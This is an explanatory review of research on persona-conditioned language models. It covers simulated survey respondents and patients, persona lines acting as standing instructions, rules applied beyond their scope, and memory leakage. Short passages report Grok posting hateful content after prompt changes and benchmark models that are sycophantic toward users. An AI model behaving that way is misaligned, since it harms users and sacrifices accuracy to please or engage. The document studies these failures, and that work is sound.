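The models were given a one-line persona, such as a person living with moderate depression, and filled in the nine-item form 50 times for each severity. All nine items are core symptoms of depression, so every item should get the same score, which is 1 for mild, 2 for moderate and 3 for severe. The predicted totals are therefore 9, 18 and 27. The official bands are lower because they allow for real patients, who may have some symptoms and not others.

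| Stated severity | Official band | Predicted total | Models' median total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mild | 5–9 | 9 | 12 |
| Moderate | 10–14 | 18 | 17 |
| Moderately severe | 15–19 | none | 21 |
| Severe | 20–27 | 27 | 25 |

The prediction is close for moderate and severe depression but too low for mild depression. The hypothesis is only an approximation. When the researchers asked about symptoms one at a time, the most likely answer matched the predicted level for 63 to 85% of items. The label "mild depression" is also ambiguous. Clinicians usually look for a total of at least 10 before diagnosing depression, so a model that interprets the label as a diagnosis might score above the mild band. To rule this out, the researchers dropped the label for two models and described only a mild effect on daily life. Between 94 and 98% of those forms still scored above the mild band.

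High totals alone could mean that the models overstate every symptom. To separate the number of symptoms from their strength, the researchers compared each simulated form with those of real people who had the same total, drawn from a national health survey of 41,714 American adults. Among forms with totals between 15 and 24, the models reported all of the first eight symptoms (the ninth item asks about thoughts of death or self-harm) at least 99% of the time. Only about half of the real people reported all eight.

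At a given total, the models exaggerate how many symptoms the patient has rather than how intense each one is. A total of 18 can come from nine symptoms at level 2, or from six at level 3 with the other three absent. The models' patients resemble the first case, with nearly every symptom present at a middling level. Real people's symptoms are more uneven. One person may hardly sleep and feel exhausted but concentrate well, and another may feel worthless but have a normal appetite. Two forms from real people with the same total differed 3.0 to 8.6 times as much as two forms from the same model.

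The fault is sameness across patients, rather than the melodrama people might expect from a model playing a depressed patient. Any single form looks plausible, and a clinician who read one transcript might find nothing wrong with it. The problem appears when ten patients all have the same nine symptoms.

The hypothesis also implies that a model will leave out real but atypical symptoms of the condition. On a questionnaire about physical symptoms, the models reported fainting in 21% of cases, compared with 76% for real people with the same totals, but reported most other symptoms too often. So the models favor typical symptoms rather than answering yes to everything.

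### People who act the part

People who play a patient might also exaggerate, since they too work from an idea of the illness. *The Average Patient* checks this against a public study in which psychologists gave university students a questionnaire on 20 symptoms of post-traumatic stress. One group of 69 had suffered a psychological or physical injury. Another 39 had no injury, but the psychologists told them that faking one would reduce their tuition fees and that nobody would find out.

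Students faking an injury left symptoms out almost as often as injured students did. At matched totals, they answered "not at all" 0.90 times as often, and the uncertainty range includes no difference. For uninjured students who answered honestly, the ratio was 0.99. When the 17 models played a genuinely injured student, none had a ratio above 0.37.

The models also responded differently from people when told to fake. The students who faked an injury didn't have higher totals than the injured students. But most of the models had higher totals when playing a faker than when playing a patient, and 15 of the 17 chose the strongest answer, "extremely", more often. Models can therefore also exaggerate intensity when the instruction suggests overstatement.

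The human comparison rests on one study with small groups, and fakers in a different sample might be less restrained. Still, people with a motive to seem ill and no symptoms of their own gave uneven answers, which makes it harder to argue that the models' pattern is simply a result of acting a part.

### Giving the model a real profile

Telling a model that patients vary only partly restores the variation found among humans. *The Average Patient* tested this on seven models, using a prompt that said most people with depression don't have every problem on the form and told the model to answer as one specific person, not as an average. Variation between forms rose from 16% of the human level to 29%. Adding a name, an age, a job and a source of stress instead raised it only to 23%. Neither change did much to make the patients leave symptoms out.

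An argument from information theory explains why. Let *Π* be the persona, *X* the completed form and *H* the entropy, a measure of how unpredictable something is, in bits. Then

$$H(X) \le H(\Pi) + \sum_{k} H(X_k \mid \Pi)$$

Simulated patients can differ only because their personas differ or because the models' answers are random. A persona that names one of four severities contributes at most 2 bits, and the models' answers to any one persona are not very random. Asking for variety adds no information to *Π* about which symptoms to drop.

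More profile text helps only if it is relevant to the answers. The researchers also used 400 published client descriptions, which could carry about 8.6 bits, enough for every client to fill in the form differently. Only 43 to 68% of the resulting answer patterns were distinct, compared with 97 to 98% for real people with the same totals. Suchecki and Florès point to a similar result in a large study of digital twins, models given a long record of one person's past answers. Twins built from answers to more than 500 questions were right 74.8% of the time, compared with 74.6% for models given only demographics.

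Adding random noise to the answers would satisfy the inequality, but it would also weaken the links between symptoms that occur together in real patients, such as poor sleep and tiredness. When the researchers added enough noise to make the simulated forms as varied as the human ones, the remaining resemblance to the human pattern of linked symptoms almost vanished.

Giving the model a real person's symptoms worked best. The researchers gave the model a survey respondent's nine answers as private background, then interviewed it about each symptom. A second model rated the transcript. These interviews reproduced between half and two thirds of the variation in the original profiles, and symptoms that the real person didn't have usually stayed absent. By contrast, simulated patients given only a severity label showed all eight main symptoms in at least 97.5% of interviews.

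The remedy is partial for two reasons. First, the interviewer asks about the symptoms listed in the profile, so the variation comes from the survey respondent and the model only has to preserve it. This is useful for a training tool, but it doesn't show that a model can invent a realistic patient. The researchers found that profiles drawn from a statistical model of the survey worked nearly as well, which helps where real records are unavailable. Second, the models still overstated mild symptoms. When a profile said that a symptom occurred on several days, five human raters who read the transcripts scored it higher in 75% of cases. Here the excess is in intensity, which suggests that correcting the number of traits in a persona won't by itself correct how strongly each one comes across.

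There is no real respondent to copy for an invented character such as Isla. The closest equivalent would be a description that states which traits she has, which she shows only faintly, and which she lacks. This is an inference from patients and survey respondents, and none of these studies tests it on an invented character.

### Where profiles do less

Over-determined answers can still be useful. In the car ban example, the model got the overall average right and correctly put city-dwellers ahead of villagers. Such averages depend mainly on how the typical answer differs between groups, so they stay accurate even when variation within each group is lost. In *When Synthetic Users Fail*, models that estimated the probability of each answer came very close to the overall distribution of American opinion, though they predicted individuals' answers no better than a lookup table. Suchecki and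 Florès cite work by Maier and colleagues on 57 surveys about personal-care products, in which simulated shoppers reproduced the human ranking of products about 90% as reliably as people reproduce their own.

Models don't always rank groups correctly. Someone choosing which group to target needs to know which one holds a view most strongly, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 picked the wrong group in half of the American comparisons and 72% of the international ones.

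Studies in which the persona made little difference pose a more direct challenge. Taday Morocho, Cima and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the Reliability of Persona-Conditioned LLMs as Synthetic Survey Respondents*, asked two models to answer 31 questions from the World Values Survey, with and without a description of a real American respondent. The description covered eight attributes, including age, education, income and religion. Adding it did not clearly improve overall agreement with the survey, and answers to most questions changed very little. The distortions were concentrated in a few questions and in underrepresented groups. The two models, Llama-2-13B and Qwen3-4B, are small and far behind current ones, so the weak effect may partly reflect a limited ability to use the description.

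That explanation doesn't fit the results of *LLMs struggle to simulate human belief updates in controlled environments* (Pohl, Mehta and colleagues, 2026), which tested six models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6. The researchers asked 391 people in the UK for their views on a universal basic income, penalty shootouts in football and weight-loss drugs, before and after reading comments from Reddit. Each model then played each participant. How closely a model matched a participant depended on whether it was given that person's initial opinion, while personas built from demographics and personality traits had no consistent effect. The models also chose the neutral position too often and, with a few exceptions, strong agreement or disagreement too rarely.

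These results conflict with over-determination less than they appear to. Pohl and colleagues measured whether a persona made answers more accurate, and a persona can change an answer a great deal without improving it. In the European survey, the profile influenced the models' answers very strongly, yet those answers matched individuals poorly. The drift towards neutral is a form of flattening, similar to what happened when nearly all the simulated Europeans were "quite interested" in politics.

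Flattening seems to be the more general of the two errors, since it appears even where the persona has little measurable effect. Exaggeration depends more on the question. Someone's age and personality have little bearing on whether they think penalty shootouts are a good way to decide a football match, and the model has no obvious stereotype to apply. But when the profile contains "Caring for nature and the environment: Very much like me" and the next line is a question about climate change, the model can base its answer on that profile entry alone.

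## Why each line of a persona acts as a standing instruction

A survey respondent can tick "strong Democrat" and then not think about the party for months. When researchers turn that answer into a persona, the model receives "You are a strong Democrat" before every decision, whether it concerns a tax bill or a guitar lesson. Michailidis and colleagues suggest that this conversion may explain much of the exaggeration in simulated people. Surveys record where people stand on each topic, but not necessarily how much they care about it. The prompt presents every answer before every decision, without indicating which ones are unimportant. Each answer therefore gains salience, which is the weight a statement has because it appears in the prompt, regardless of its importance to the person described.

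A simple formula shows what goes missing. Suppose someone is deciding whether to follow a stranger online, and write the overall pull on that decision, *d*, as

$$u(d) = \sum_k w_k(d)\,x_k$$

Here *xₖ* is the person's position on matter *k*, and *wₖ(d)* is how much that matter counts in decision *d*. When a strong Democrat goes online for gardening tips, *x* for party is large, but *w* for party is close to 0. In older agent-based simulations, the programmer set both numbers. A written persona supplies only the positions, so the model has to infer the weights. According to the salience explanation, the model sets *w* too high for a matter just because the prompt mentions it.

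Political scientists have long argued that these weights are small for most people. *Latent-Predisposition Personas for Heterogeneous and Reliable LLM Survey Simulation* (Bang, Kim and Min, 2026) starts from Philip Converse's 1964 argument that only politically engaged citizens hold views that fit together into an ideology. The paper's simulated Americans behaved as if everyone were that engaged. Across three model families and three US surveys, their opinions on unrelated issues, such as climate policy and veterans' health care, were 1.6 to 4.6 times as strongly correlated as those of real people.

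### Removing the partisan lines

Michailidis and colleagues tested the effect of removing the partisan lines from a persona. They sampled respondents from the 2020 American National Election Studies, a survey of US voters, and wrote a persona for each. One persona is a married 32-year-old data analyst in California who likes wine tasting and podcasts and considers herself slightly liberal. She is also a strong Democrat who voted for Joe Biden, loves scientists and journalists, and hates Donald Trump and the National Rifle Association.

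The loves and hates come from "feeling thermometers", on which respondents rate people and groups from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm). A rating of 90 or more became "You love" and a rating of 10 or less became "You hate". This conversion introduces some of the distortion before the model reads anything. For example, a respondent who gave the rifle association a 10 gets a persona that always hates it, while one who gave it an 11 gets a persona with no line about it.

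The researchers removed the list of loves and hates first, then the party identity as well, and finally the past vote. Every version kept the person's ideology, the problems they thought most important for the country, their demographics and their interests. Each persona then answered a questionnaire, with every question in a separate call. It covered warmth towards the two parties, whether each party's members are honest, generous, selfish or mean (among other traits), and whom the persona would follow on social media. The last row of the table comes from a simulated social network that the same personas joined afterwards.

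| Measure | Full persona | No loves and hates | Party also removed | Past vote also removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gap in warmth towards the parties | 15 points above the survey | Matches the survey | Below the survey | Below the survey |
| Good traits credited to own party, bad ones to the other | Almost always | Unchanged | Less often | Less often |
| Preference for following one's own party | At its maximum | Unchanged | Weaker | Weaker still |
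| Cross-party ties in the network | Virtually none | Unchanged | Near a real network's level for Republicans | Near that level for Democrats too |

With the full persona, every Democratic agent described Republicans as hypocritical, selfish and mean, and every Republican agent described Democrats the same way. Deleting the list of people and groups the agent hates did not change these judgments; only deleting the party label softened them. Deleting the lines derived from thermometer ratings was enough to bring the thermometer gap down to the human level. Each line mainly affected the questions closest to it in wording or subject, much as single profile entries had too much influence on the simulated Europeans' answers.

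These results fit the salience explanation but don't rule out others. Deleting a sentence removes information as well as emphasis, and a model that isn't told someone's party should give milder answers about parties however much weight it gives the rest of the persona. The 15-point excess is better evidence, because the full persona contained what respondents had said about themselves and the model still portrayed them as more partisan than they were. But the excess could also come from a stereotype of the "strong Democrat" learned in training. Michailidis and colleagues offer salience only as a possible explanation.

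A bare statement of someone's politics can also have little effect. When Nudo and colleagues gave DeepSeek only a numerical score for a user's political leaning, about 45% of the replies it wrote as Republican users leaned Republican. The share rose to 95% when they replaced the score with the user's bio and past posts. Lines in a prompt can therefore differ greatly in how strongly they affect a model's replies.

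### The simulated network

The main simulation ran ten times for each version of the persona, each time with 500 of these agents on a Twitter-like platform for 5,000 steps. At each step an agent saw ten posts and could repost one, share a news headline with a comment, or do nothing. After reposting, the agent saw the post author's short public biography and follower count and decided whether to follow that author.

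The E-I index measures how far such a network divides along party lines:

$$EI = \frac{EL - IL}{EL + IL}$$

*EL* is the number of links between the parties and *IL* is the number within them, so −1 means complete segregation. For comparison, Michailidis and colleagues cite a study of US state legislators on Twitter in which 21.5% of connections crossed party lines. That gives an index of (21.5 − 78.5) / 100 = −0.57. The full personas came close to −1, even though half of each feed came from an algorithm that favoured posts by the opposing party.

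Each agent had an internal persona, which was part of every prompt it received, and a public biography, which was the only description other agents saw. Removing partisan statements from the biographies alone barely changed the network. Removing them from the internal personas as well moved it strongly towards integration, and the largest shift came when the loves and hates and the party label were all removed. The segregation therefore came mostly from the agents' own internal personas, rather than from the labels they could see on others.

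The agents' tendency to form tight clusters did not differ significantly in any version. Under the full persona, the most partisan agents also received more reposts, and this advantage weakened as lines were removed.

The reported figures come from GPT-4o-mini, now an old, small model. Three other models, including GPT-5.4 mini, gave consistent results, though the researchers ran GPT-5.4 mini on a smaller network because of its cost. None of the four is near the current frontier. Bang and colleagues found no sign that newer models avoid the problem. GPT-6.1 Sol, the strongest of the three models they tested, exaggerated party divisions the most.

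### Why no version matches every benchmark

Removing the persona's lines about loves and hates brings the agents' warmth towards the parties to the level in the survey, but the agents still refuse to follow opponents. When enough lines are removed to make the network look realistic, the agents express weaker feelings about the parties than the real respondents did.

Deleting a line from a persona removes its influence from every decision at once. A real Democrat's party might matter a lot when she rates the two parties and hardly at all when she judges whether a stranger is mean. In the notation above, *w* needs a different value for each decision, which neither keeping nor deleting the line can provide. This is an inference from the pattern of results, but it would explain why each removal fixes one measure and worsens another or leaves it unchanged.

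The benchmarks also describe different people. The survey covers ordinary voters in 2020. One of the Twitter studies covers elected officials, and the other covers users who followed politicians during the 2012 election. Among those users, 33% of liberals and 20% of conservatives followed someone on the other side. With all three kinds of line removed, 46% of Democratic agents and 22.4% of Republican agents said they would follow an opponent. There is no strong reason to expect personas of ordinary voters to match users who are probably keener partisans, so the closeness of the Republican figure to the 20% benchmark may not mean that the simulation succeeded.

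Whether the agents match human behaviour can also depend on which study a researcher compares them with. The stripped-down Republican agents were more reluctant than the Democratic ones to follow opponents, which resembles the 2012 data, but a later field experiment on Twitter found that Republicans and Democrats favoured their own side equally. Michailidis and colleagues conclude that removing lines can show how much a result depends on the persona's wording, but should not be used to search for the correct persona.

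### The soccer test

If partisan lines have too much influence, adding other lines might dilute them. Michailidis and colleagues gave half the agents the sentence "You love soccer" and the other half "You hate soccer", then ran the network again. Political division stayed the same in every version of the persona.

The soccer line did have its own effect. As the political lines disappeared, the agents increasingly sorted themselves by their feelings about soccer, although the increase was uneven and soon levelled off. Few people would choose whom to follow based on soccer, but it gained influence over the agents because fewer other lines remained in their personas, as the salience explanation predicts.

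However, agents always divided far less over soccer than over politics, and adding a trivial line to a persona did not weaken the effect of the political lines. This counts against a simple version of the explanation in which every sentence has equal weight. The gap may be partly due to the setting, since party is relevant more often than soccer on a platform where agents share news headlines, and partly due to the personas having one sentence about soccer but several about politics.

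Bang and colleagues got a similar result from a survey. They added hobbies and daily routines to personas that otherwise listed only demographics, party and ideology. This changed the gap between simulated Democrats and Republicans from 1.75 to 1.67 times the human gap on Qwen3.8-27B, and from 1.95 to 1.97 times on Gemma 4.

Lines about politics worked much better. Bang and colleagues told some personas, for example, that their views on taxes were "noticeably more conservative" than those of most people who shared their general politics. They assigned these departures at random and made them more common for personas described as less interested in politics. The departures and statements about personal values together reduced the party gap to 1.12 times the human level on Qwen and 1.15 on Gemma. With only the departures removed, the gap rose to 1.42 and 1.83.

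Even these corrections behaved like standing instructions. When the prompt stated departures on only three of the five topics, opinions on the other two stayed as strongly correlated with the rest as before. Within a named topic, GPT-6.1 Sol applied the departure to every question, so its answers were about twice as strongly correlated as real people's. A person who is unusually conservative about taxes may still want a higher rate for millionaires, but the model tends to make that person conservative about every tax.

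### How much a single line weighs

Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Do Persona Effects Generalize in Language Models?*, measured the pull of one attribute at a time. They asked a model to choose between answers A and B under two prompts that differed in a single attribute, such as high or low tolerance for risk, and calculated

$$d = \log\frac{p(A \mid q, P_1)}{p(B \mid q, P_1)} - \log\frac{p(A \mid q, P_2)}{p(B \mid q, P_2)}$$

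Here *q* is the question, and *P₁* and *P₂* are the two prompts. If changing the attribute raises the probability of A from 50% to 73%, *d* is about 1. If the line makes no difference, *d* is 0.

Researchers estimated how strongly each of 57 persona attributes affected small open models, before and after the training that turns a base model into an assistant. Training changed these weights unevenly. In OLMo-3, the first stage strengthened the effect in 157 of 171 combinations of attribute and task, but weakened the effect of gender in all three kinds of task. Rewording the prompts also changed the effects. In all six models tested this way, relationships estimated from the old prompts predicted the effects of the new prompts less well than relationships estimated from the new prompts themselves. A line's weight therefore depends on the model and the exact wording, so a persona that seems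 balanced in one model may be lopsided in another.

How much weight a model gives a line also depends on the question. In Suchecki and Florès's European survey, how respondents felt about their household income made up 36% of what the profile could predict about GPT-5-mini's answers on life satisfaction, but 9% for answers on confidence in taking part in politics. Models do select among the lines they receive, so "always active" is best read as meaning that each line is always available and easily given too much weight.

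Michailidis and colleagues suggest building personas from interviews, in which people mostly raise what matters to them. This might help, but *When Persona Attributes Improve Population Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) gives some reason for doubt. It cites research in which interviews best predicted people's survey answers, though structured survey data did about as well. However, predicting individuals' answers accurately is a different goal from avoiding exaggeration, so the suggestion remains largely untested.

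### "You never talk about politics"

Michailidis and colleagues warn that trying to limit a topic with a line such as "You never talk about politics" may instead make the topic more prominent, though they did not test such a line. They base this warning on *Don't Think of the White Bear* (Mann, Saxena and colleagues, 2025), which studied whether language models show ironic rebound, the tendency of people told not to think of a white bear to think of one.

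Mann and colleagues gave nine open models prompts that named a topic and banned a word. One prompt contained a request for text about farm animals, the instruction "Do not mention sheep", and then a sentence about cows and pigs. They varied the amount and type of text after the ban and measured the probability that the banned word would come next. In most of the models, the banned word was much more probable soon after the ban than after a long stretch of text. This rebound was strongest when the intervening text was about the same topic. GPT-OSS-20B was the exception, with little or no rebound.

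This is weaker evidence for rebound than it sounds. The main measure compares the banned word's probability soon after the ban with its probability much later, but any recently mentioned word might become less likely as the text goes on. Showing that the ban backfired requires comparing the results with those from the same prompt without the ban. Mann and colleagues describe this comparison, but their reported rebound figures use the main measure instead. They also recorded probabilities rather than written replies, and several of the models were base models with no training in following instructions.

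*Semantic Gravity Wells* (Rana, 2026) compared how one model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, completed 2,500 phrases with one word, with and without an instruction not to use the obvious word. The more probable that word was without the instruction, the more often the model used it when told not to, from 5% of samples for the least probable words to 44% for the most probable.

Naming the forbidden word raised its probability in 27% of the prompts where the model broke the rule and 13% of those where it obeyed, or about one in six prompts overall. This rebound does occur in the model, but most failures happened because the ban lowered the word's probability too little.

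When the model used a banned word that was already very likely, the ban had typically suppressed it too weakly. The model rarely used banned words that were unlikely to begin with, but when it did, the ban itself had usually made the word more likely. If the same holds for personas, "You never talk about politics" would be too weak in an argument about an election and would occasionally introduce politics into a chat about gardening. This is a guess, because avoiding a subject across a conversation is a different task from avoiding one word in a one-word answer.

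Bang and colleagues used a related line, "You rarely follow politics", which describes a low level of interest without forbidding anything. Their personas became more realistic, but every version they report with that line also added statements about personal values or specific issues, so the effect of the line alone is unknown.

### Grok in July 2025

The same problem occurred in a public product during the MechaHitler episode. xAI traced Grok's messages of 8 July to a code update that had added outdated instructions to the bot's prompt. The update was live for 16 hours, according to Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'*. xAI had also blamed an "unauthorized modification" for Grok's conduct in a separate incident in May, according to NPR's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot, Grok, started calling itself 'MechaHitler'* (2025).

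xAI says it ran "multiple ablations" to find the cause, removing parts of the prompt and checking what changed, much as Michailidis and colleagues did with their personas. The software developer Willison (2025) quotes the three instructions that xAI held responsible. One described the bot's character as blunt and "not afraid to offend people who are politically correct". Another was to understand the tone and context of a post and reflect them in the response. The third was to reply "just like a human" and keep the reply engaging.

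Each of these lines could produce a lively reply to a post about football, and none mentions Jews or Hitler, but they applied equally when the post was hateful. xAI concluded that the instruction to reflect a post's tone led the bot to prioritize consistency with earlier posts in the thread over responding responsibly or refusing. Trying to be engaging could also override its "core values". The added text also told the bot to seek truth and stay neutral, but this evidently did not outweigh the other instructions.

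Nudo and colleagues saw a milder form of this in their simulated X users. When they gave models 30 of a user's past posts, most of the models wrote replies more toxic than the typical post in the sample. Some of Gemini's replies clustered at the level of the most toxic post. A model told to match a person's tone may imitate the most striking examples of it.

xAI's explanation may be incomplete. Willison points out that the line about the politically correct does not appear in the history of prompts that xAI had published. Fortune (2025) reported a separate change to the published prompt that same week, which told Grok to treat subjective viewpoints from the media as biased and not to avoid "politically incorrect" claims that it could substantiate. xAI's list of responsible lines includes neither instruction, and its account gives no results from the ablations, so outsiders cannot tell how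 much each line contributed.

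## Instructions and preferences applied where they do not belong

None of the lines that xAI blamed for Grok's July posts specified when it applied. But a model can apply an instruction too widely even when the wording sets a limit. Suppose a user tells a model, "Don't use emojis when drafting emails to my boss." If the model then leaves emojis out of a birthday message to the user's sister because of that instruction, it has made a scope error, since the user meant the rule only for emails to the boss.

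The emoji rule comes from *RLVF*, an early study of the problem by Stephan, Khazatsky and colleagues (2024), who call it overgeneralization. They divide requests into three kinds, and the table applies this division to the emoji rule and to one of the rules they tested.

| Kind of request | No emojis in emails to the boss | Code only, no explanation, for specific Python questions |
|---|---|---|
| In-scope: the rule applies | An email asking the boss for Friday off | Write a basic queue class in Python |
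| Near-scope: the request looks related, but the rule does not apply | An email inviting a friend to dinner | Name some good C++ libraries for trees |
| Out-of-scope: the request is unrelated | A recipe for lentil soup | When did the Haitian revolution begin? |

### Why better obedience brought more spillover

Stephan and colleagues wrote 50 rules, generated 50 more with GPT-4, and taught them to Mistral-7B-Instruct, a small open model, in several ways. They compared the model's replies with those it gave before learning the rule. For requests the rule covers, the score runs from −1 to 1 and measures how much better the new reply follows the rule. For all other requests, the score is the size of any change in either direction, so the ideal is 0.

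| Method | Improvement where the rule applies | Change where it does not |
|---|---|---|
| Rule in the prompt | 0.677 | 0.503 |
| Rule in the prompt, reasoning first about whether it applies | 0.402 | 0.246 |
| Training on replies that follow the rule | 0.470 | 0.269 |
| Training on pairs of replies, in-scope requests only | 0.326 | 0.517 |
| C3PO, the researchers' method | 0.563 | 0.150 |

With the existing methods, the better the model followed a rule where it applied, the more its other replies tended to change, even though the prompt told it to use the rule only where relevant. Making the model first consider whether the rule was relevant halved this spillover, but also made it miss many cases where the rule applied.

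Training has a similar problem when the instruction applies to every example. If the examples are all emails to the boss with the emojis removed, they fit the rule "no emojis" as well as they fit "no emojis to my boss", so training on them doesn't penalize the model for learning the broader rule.

### How C3PO teaches the boundary

C3PO, short for Contextualized Critiques with Constrained Preference Optimization, adds examples of where the rule stops. GPT-4 reads the rule, lists categories of request where it might matter, and writes in-scope and near-scope requests for each category. The out-of-scope requests come from an existing general collection. The method then builds three datasets:

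- The in-scope dataset pairs each request with two replies, the model's original and its own revision of that reply to follow the rule.
- The near-scope dataset pairs each request with the model's original reply.
- The out-of-scope dataset does the same for unrelated requests.

Training minimizes a loss, a number that measures how far the model is from the desired behaviour:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}(D_{\text{in}}) + \lambda_1 \mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}}(D_{\text{out}}) + \lambda_2 \mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}}(D_{\text{near}})$$

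The first term makes the model adopt the rule. It uses direct preference optimization (DPO), a way of training on pairs of better and worse replies:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\mathbb{E}\left[\log \sigma\left(\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y^+ \mid x)}{\pi_0(y^+ \mid x)} - \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y^- \mid x)}{\pi_0(y^- \mid x)}\right)\right]$$

Here *y⁺* is the revised reply to request *x*, *y⁻* is the original, *π₀* is the model before training and *π_θ* is the model in training. The function *σ* maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. At the start the two models are identical, so the bracket is 0 and the loss is about 0.69. If training doubles the probability of the email without emojis and halves the probability of the email with emojis, the loss falls to about 0.22.

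The other two terms use supervised fine-tuning (SFT) to raise the probability of the model's original replies to near-scope and out-of-scope requests. They preserve the model's old behaviour where the rule doesn't apply, and the weights *λ₁* and *λ₂* set how strongly. Without these terms, the spillover is more than three times as large, and the model also follows the rule less well where it does apply (fourth row of the results table).

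The paper reports that C3PO reduces overgeneralization by 30%. The overgeneralization score was 0.503 with the rule in the prompt and 0.150 with C3PO. That is a drop of about 35 points on a 100-point scale, or 70%, so the reported 30% seems to refer to points. C3PO also modestly reduced obedience to the rule where it applied.

The method can only teach the boundary that GPT-4 infers from the rule. That boundary is easy to infer for a rule about using emojis in messages to a boss. It would be harder to infer for "you value first principles", because someone would have to decide which of a tutor's conversations should show no sign of it. Rules like these and users' preferences are evidence about personas only by analogy. A rule specifies one behaviour in certain cases, whereas a persona is supposed to affect many replies to some degree.

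### Assistants that remember their users

Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude can now collect preferences themselves by storing facts from past conversations, such as a user's vegetarian diet. Assistants often insert these facts into the prompt of every new conversation. Three benchmarks from 2026 test what models do when a stored fact is irrelevant to the request.

*How Does Personalized Memory Shape LLM Behavior?* (Feng, Gan and colleagues, 2026) introduces RPEval. It gives the example of a user who likes music with a strong rhythm and asks for audio to fall asleep to. The stored preference can lead a model to suggest fast tracks. *OP-Bench* (Hu, Long and colleagues, 2026) has 1,700 test questions based on the long dialogue histories of 20 people. *PersistBench* (Pulipaka, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tests whether memories from one part of a user's life leak into answers about another.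 OP-Bench and PersistBench also cover sycophancy, which means agreeing with the user at the expense of accuracy or neutrality.

| | RPEval | OP-Bench | PersistBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task | Classify each preference as one to ignore, to use as support or to let dominate the answer; also write replies | Answer questions with a memory system attached | Answer questions with 4 to 16 memories in the system prompt |
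| Models | Qwen2.5-7B, DeepSeek-V3, GPT-4.1, GPT-5 | GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash, DeepSeek-V3.2 and three Qwen3 models | 18 models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro |
| Errors | Over-narrow, redundant, impractical or wordy replies; relevant preferences ignored | Irrelevance, repetition, sycophancy | Leakage between domains, sycophancy, helpful memories unused |
| Main result | Models correctly ignored an irrelevant preference in 6 to 38% of cases, people in 86% | Adding memory lowered scores by 26.2 to 61.1% | Median failure rates of 53% for leakage and 97.8% for sycophancy |

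The RPEval result is the easiest to interpret, because people did the same task. Feng and colleagues told every model to consider whether the preferences applied, but the models treated most irrelevant ones as relevant. They seldom ignored a useful preference. When a question came with several preferences, people classified all of them correctly 73% of the time, and no model exceeded 6%.

PersistBench is a stress test, so ordinary conversations should go wrong less often than its rates suggest. Pulipaka and colleagues used an automated search to find combinations of memories and questions that made models fail, then tested each combination three times and counted it as a failure if even one reply was bad. Under this rule, a leakage rate of 53% could mean that as few as 18% of individual replies leaked, if each failed combination had only one bad reply. The differences between models are more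 informative, with GPT-5.2 leaking on 4% of combinations and a reasoning version of Qwen3 on 91%.

A model can also have a low leakage rate because it underuses memory in general. GPT-4o leaked on only 13% of items, but it failed to make full use of helpful memories on 53%. Claude Opus 4.5 leaked on 18% and failed to make full use of helpful memories on only 2%, so a model can keep leakage fairly low and still use the memories that help.

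The percentages from OP-Bench compare each model with the same model without memory. A model that knows nothing about a user's hobbies can't bring them up, so some of the drop is unavoidable. Comparisons between memory systems are more informative. GPT-4o-mini scored 78 out of 100 for leaving personal details out of wholly unrelated answers when a simple system fetched passages from past dialogues. It scored 38 with MemU, one of the more elaborate systems that summarize memories or build up a picture of the user. Such a summary is more like a persona description than a few retrieved remarks are, so the result may also apply to assigned identities.

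It is unclear whether newer or larger models do better. Feng and colleagues report that more capable models were worse at ignoring irrelevant preferences, but their figures are mixed. When several preferences were given and all were irrelevant, GPT-5 never rejected them all, while the small Qwen2.5-7B did so 12% of the time. But with a single preference, Qwen2.5-7B was the worst of the four models. Pulipaka and colleagues found no consistent effect of size. In *Evaluating the Hidden Costs of Personalization in Large Language Models*, the larger Qwen3 and Llama models brought up irrelevant details less often than the smaller ones.

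### What draws a model to the wrong fact

Hu and colleagues measured attention, which is how a model weighs earlier words when it produces the next one. Relative to length, the models gave the stored memories more than twice as much attention as the user's question. Feng and colleagues found that when a user wanted a gift for a cat, the model raised the probability of words from an irrelevant preference, such as "reunion" and "lively", which pushed the answer towards a party. Both findings fit the idea of salience, in which text gains influence by being in the prompt, although high attention to a memory doesn't prove that it caused the error.

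How the memories relate to the question also matters. When Pulipaka and colleagues shuffled the memories between test items, so that each question came with facts about somebody else's life, failures fell to between a half and a twelfth of their previous rate. The models evidently ignored many unrelated facts and were most likely to misapply those with a superficial link to the question, such as a shared phrase or a broad common theme.

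*PersEvalBench* (2026), which tests whether judge models detect misused personal information, includes an example of a preference applied to an unrelated request. While planning a concert, a user says they only see original artists, not tribute acts. When they later ask for a restaurant for their parents' anniversary, the reply recommends "the original Osteria Barolo" because of the rule about concerts.

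### Is it reasonable to use a stated fact?

The model's behaviour is defensible, since people generally mention a fact because it matters. Feng and colleagues draw on the philosopher Paul Grice, who in 1975 described how listeners fill in what speakers leave unsaid. If a friend says that Alex is allergic to nuts and then asks where to take Alex for lunch, anyone would take the allergy into account. Similarly, the makers of the study app chose to mention Isla's ten years at sea, so a model that brings up the sea is making a reasonable guess about what they want. The same defence applies to the benchmarks, which add irrelevant facts to questions when a cooperative speaker would usually leave them out.

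How safely a model can assume that a fact in its context is relevant depends on why the fact is there. A friend who mentions an allergy with lunch in mind means it to affect the choice of food. But when software inserts the same memories into every conversation, nobody has chosen them for the current question. A system prompt is an intermediate case, because its writer chose each line deliberately but without knowing what the user would ask. The line "You spent ten years at sea" is probably meant for some conversations, but that gives the model little reason to use it when a student asks for help finding a train.

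The model also overapplies preferences that the user has explicitly qualified. In another example from *PersEvalBench*, a user with severe social anxiety requires private one-to-one sessions and mentions once that she prefers female practitioners "if possible". When she urgently needs a dermatologist, the model makes the practitioner's sex the main criterion, which gives the preference more weight than her wording justifies.

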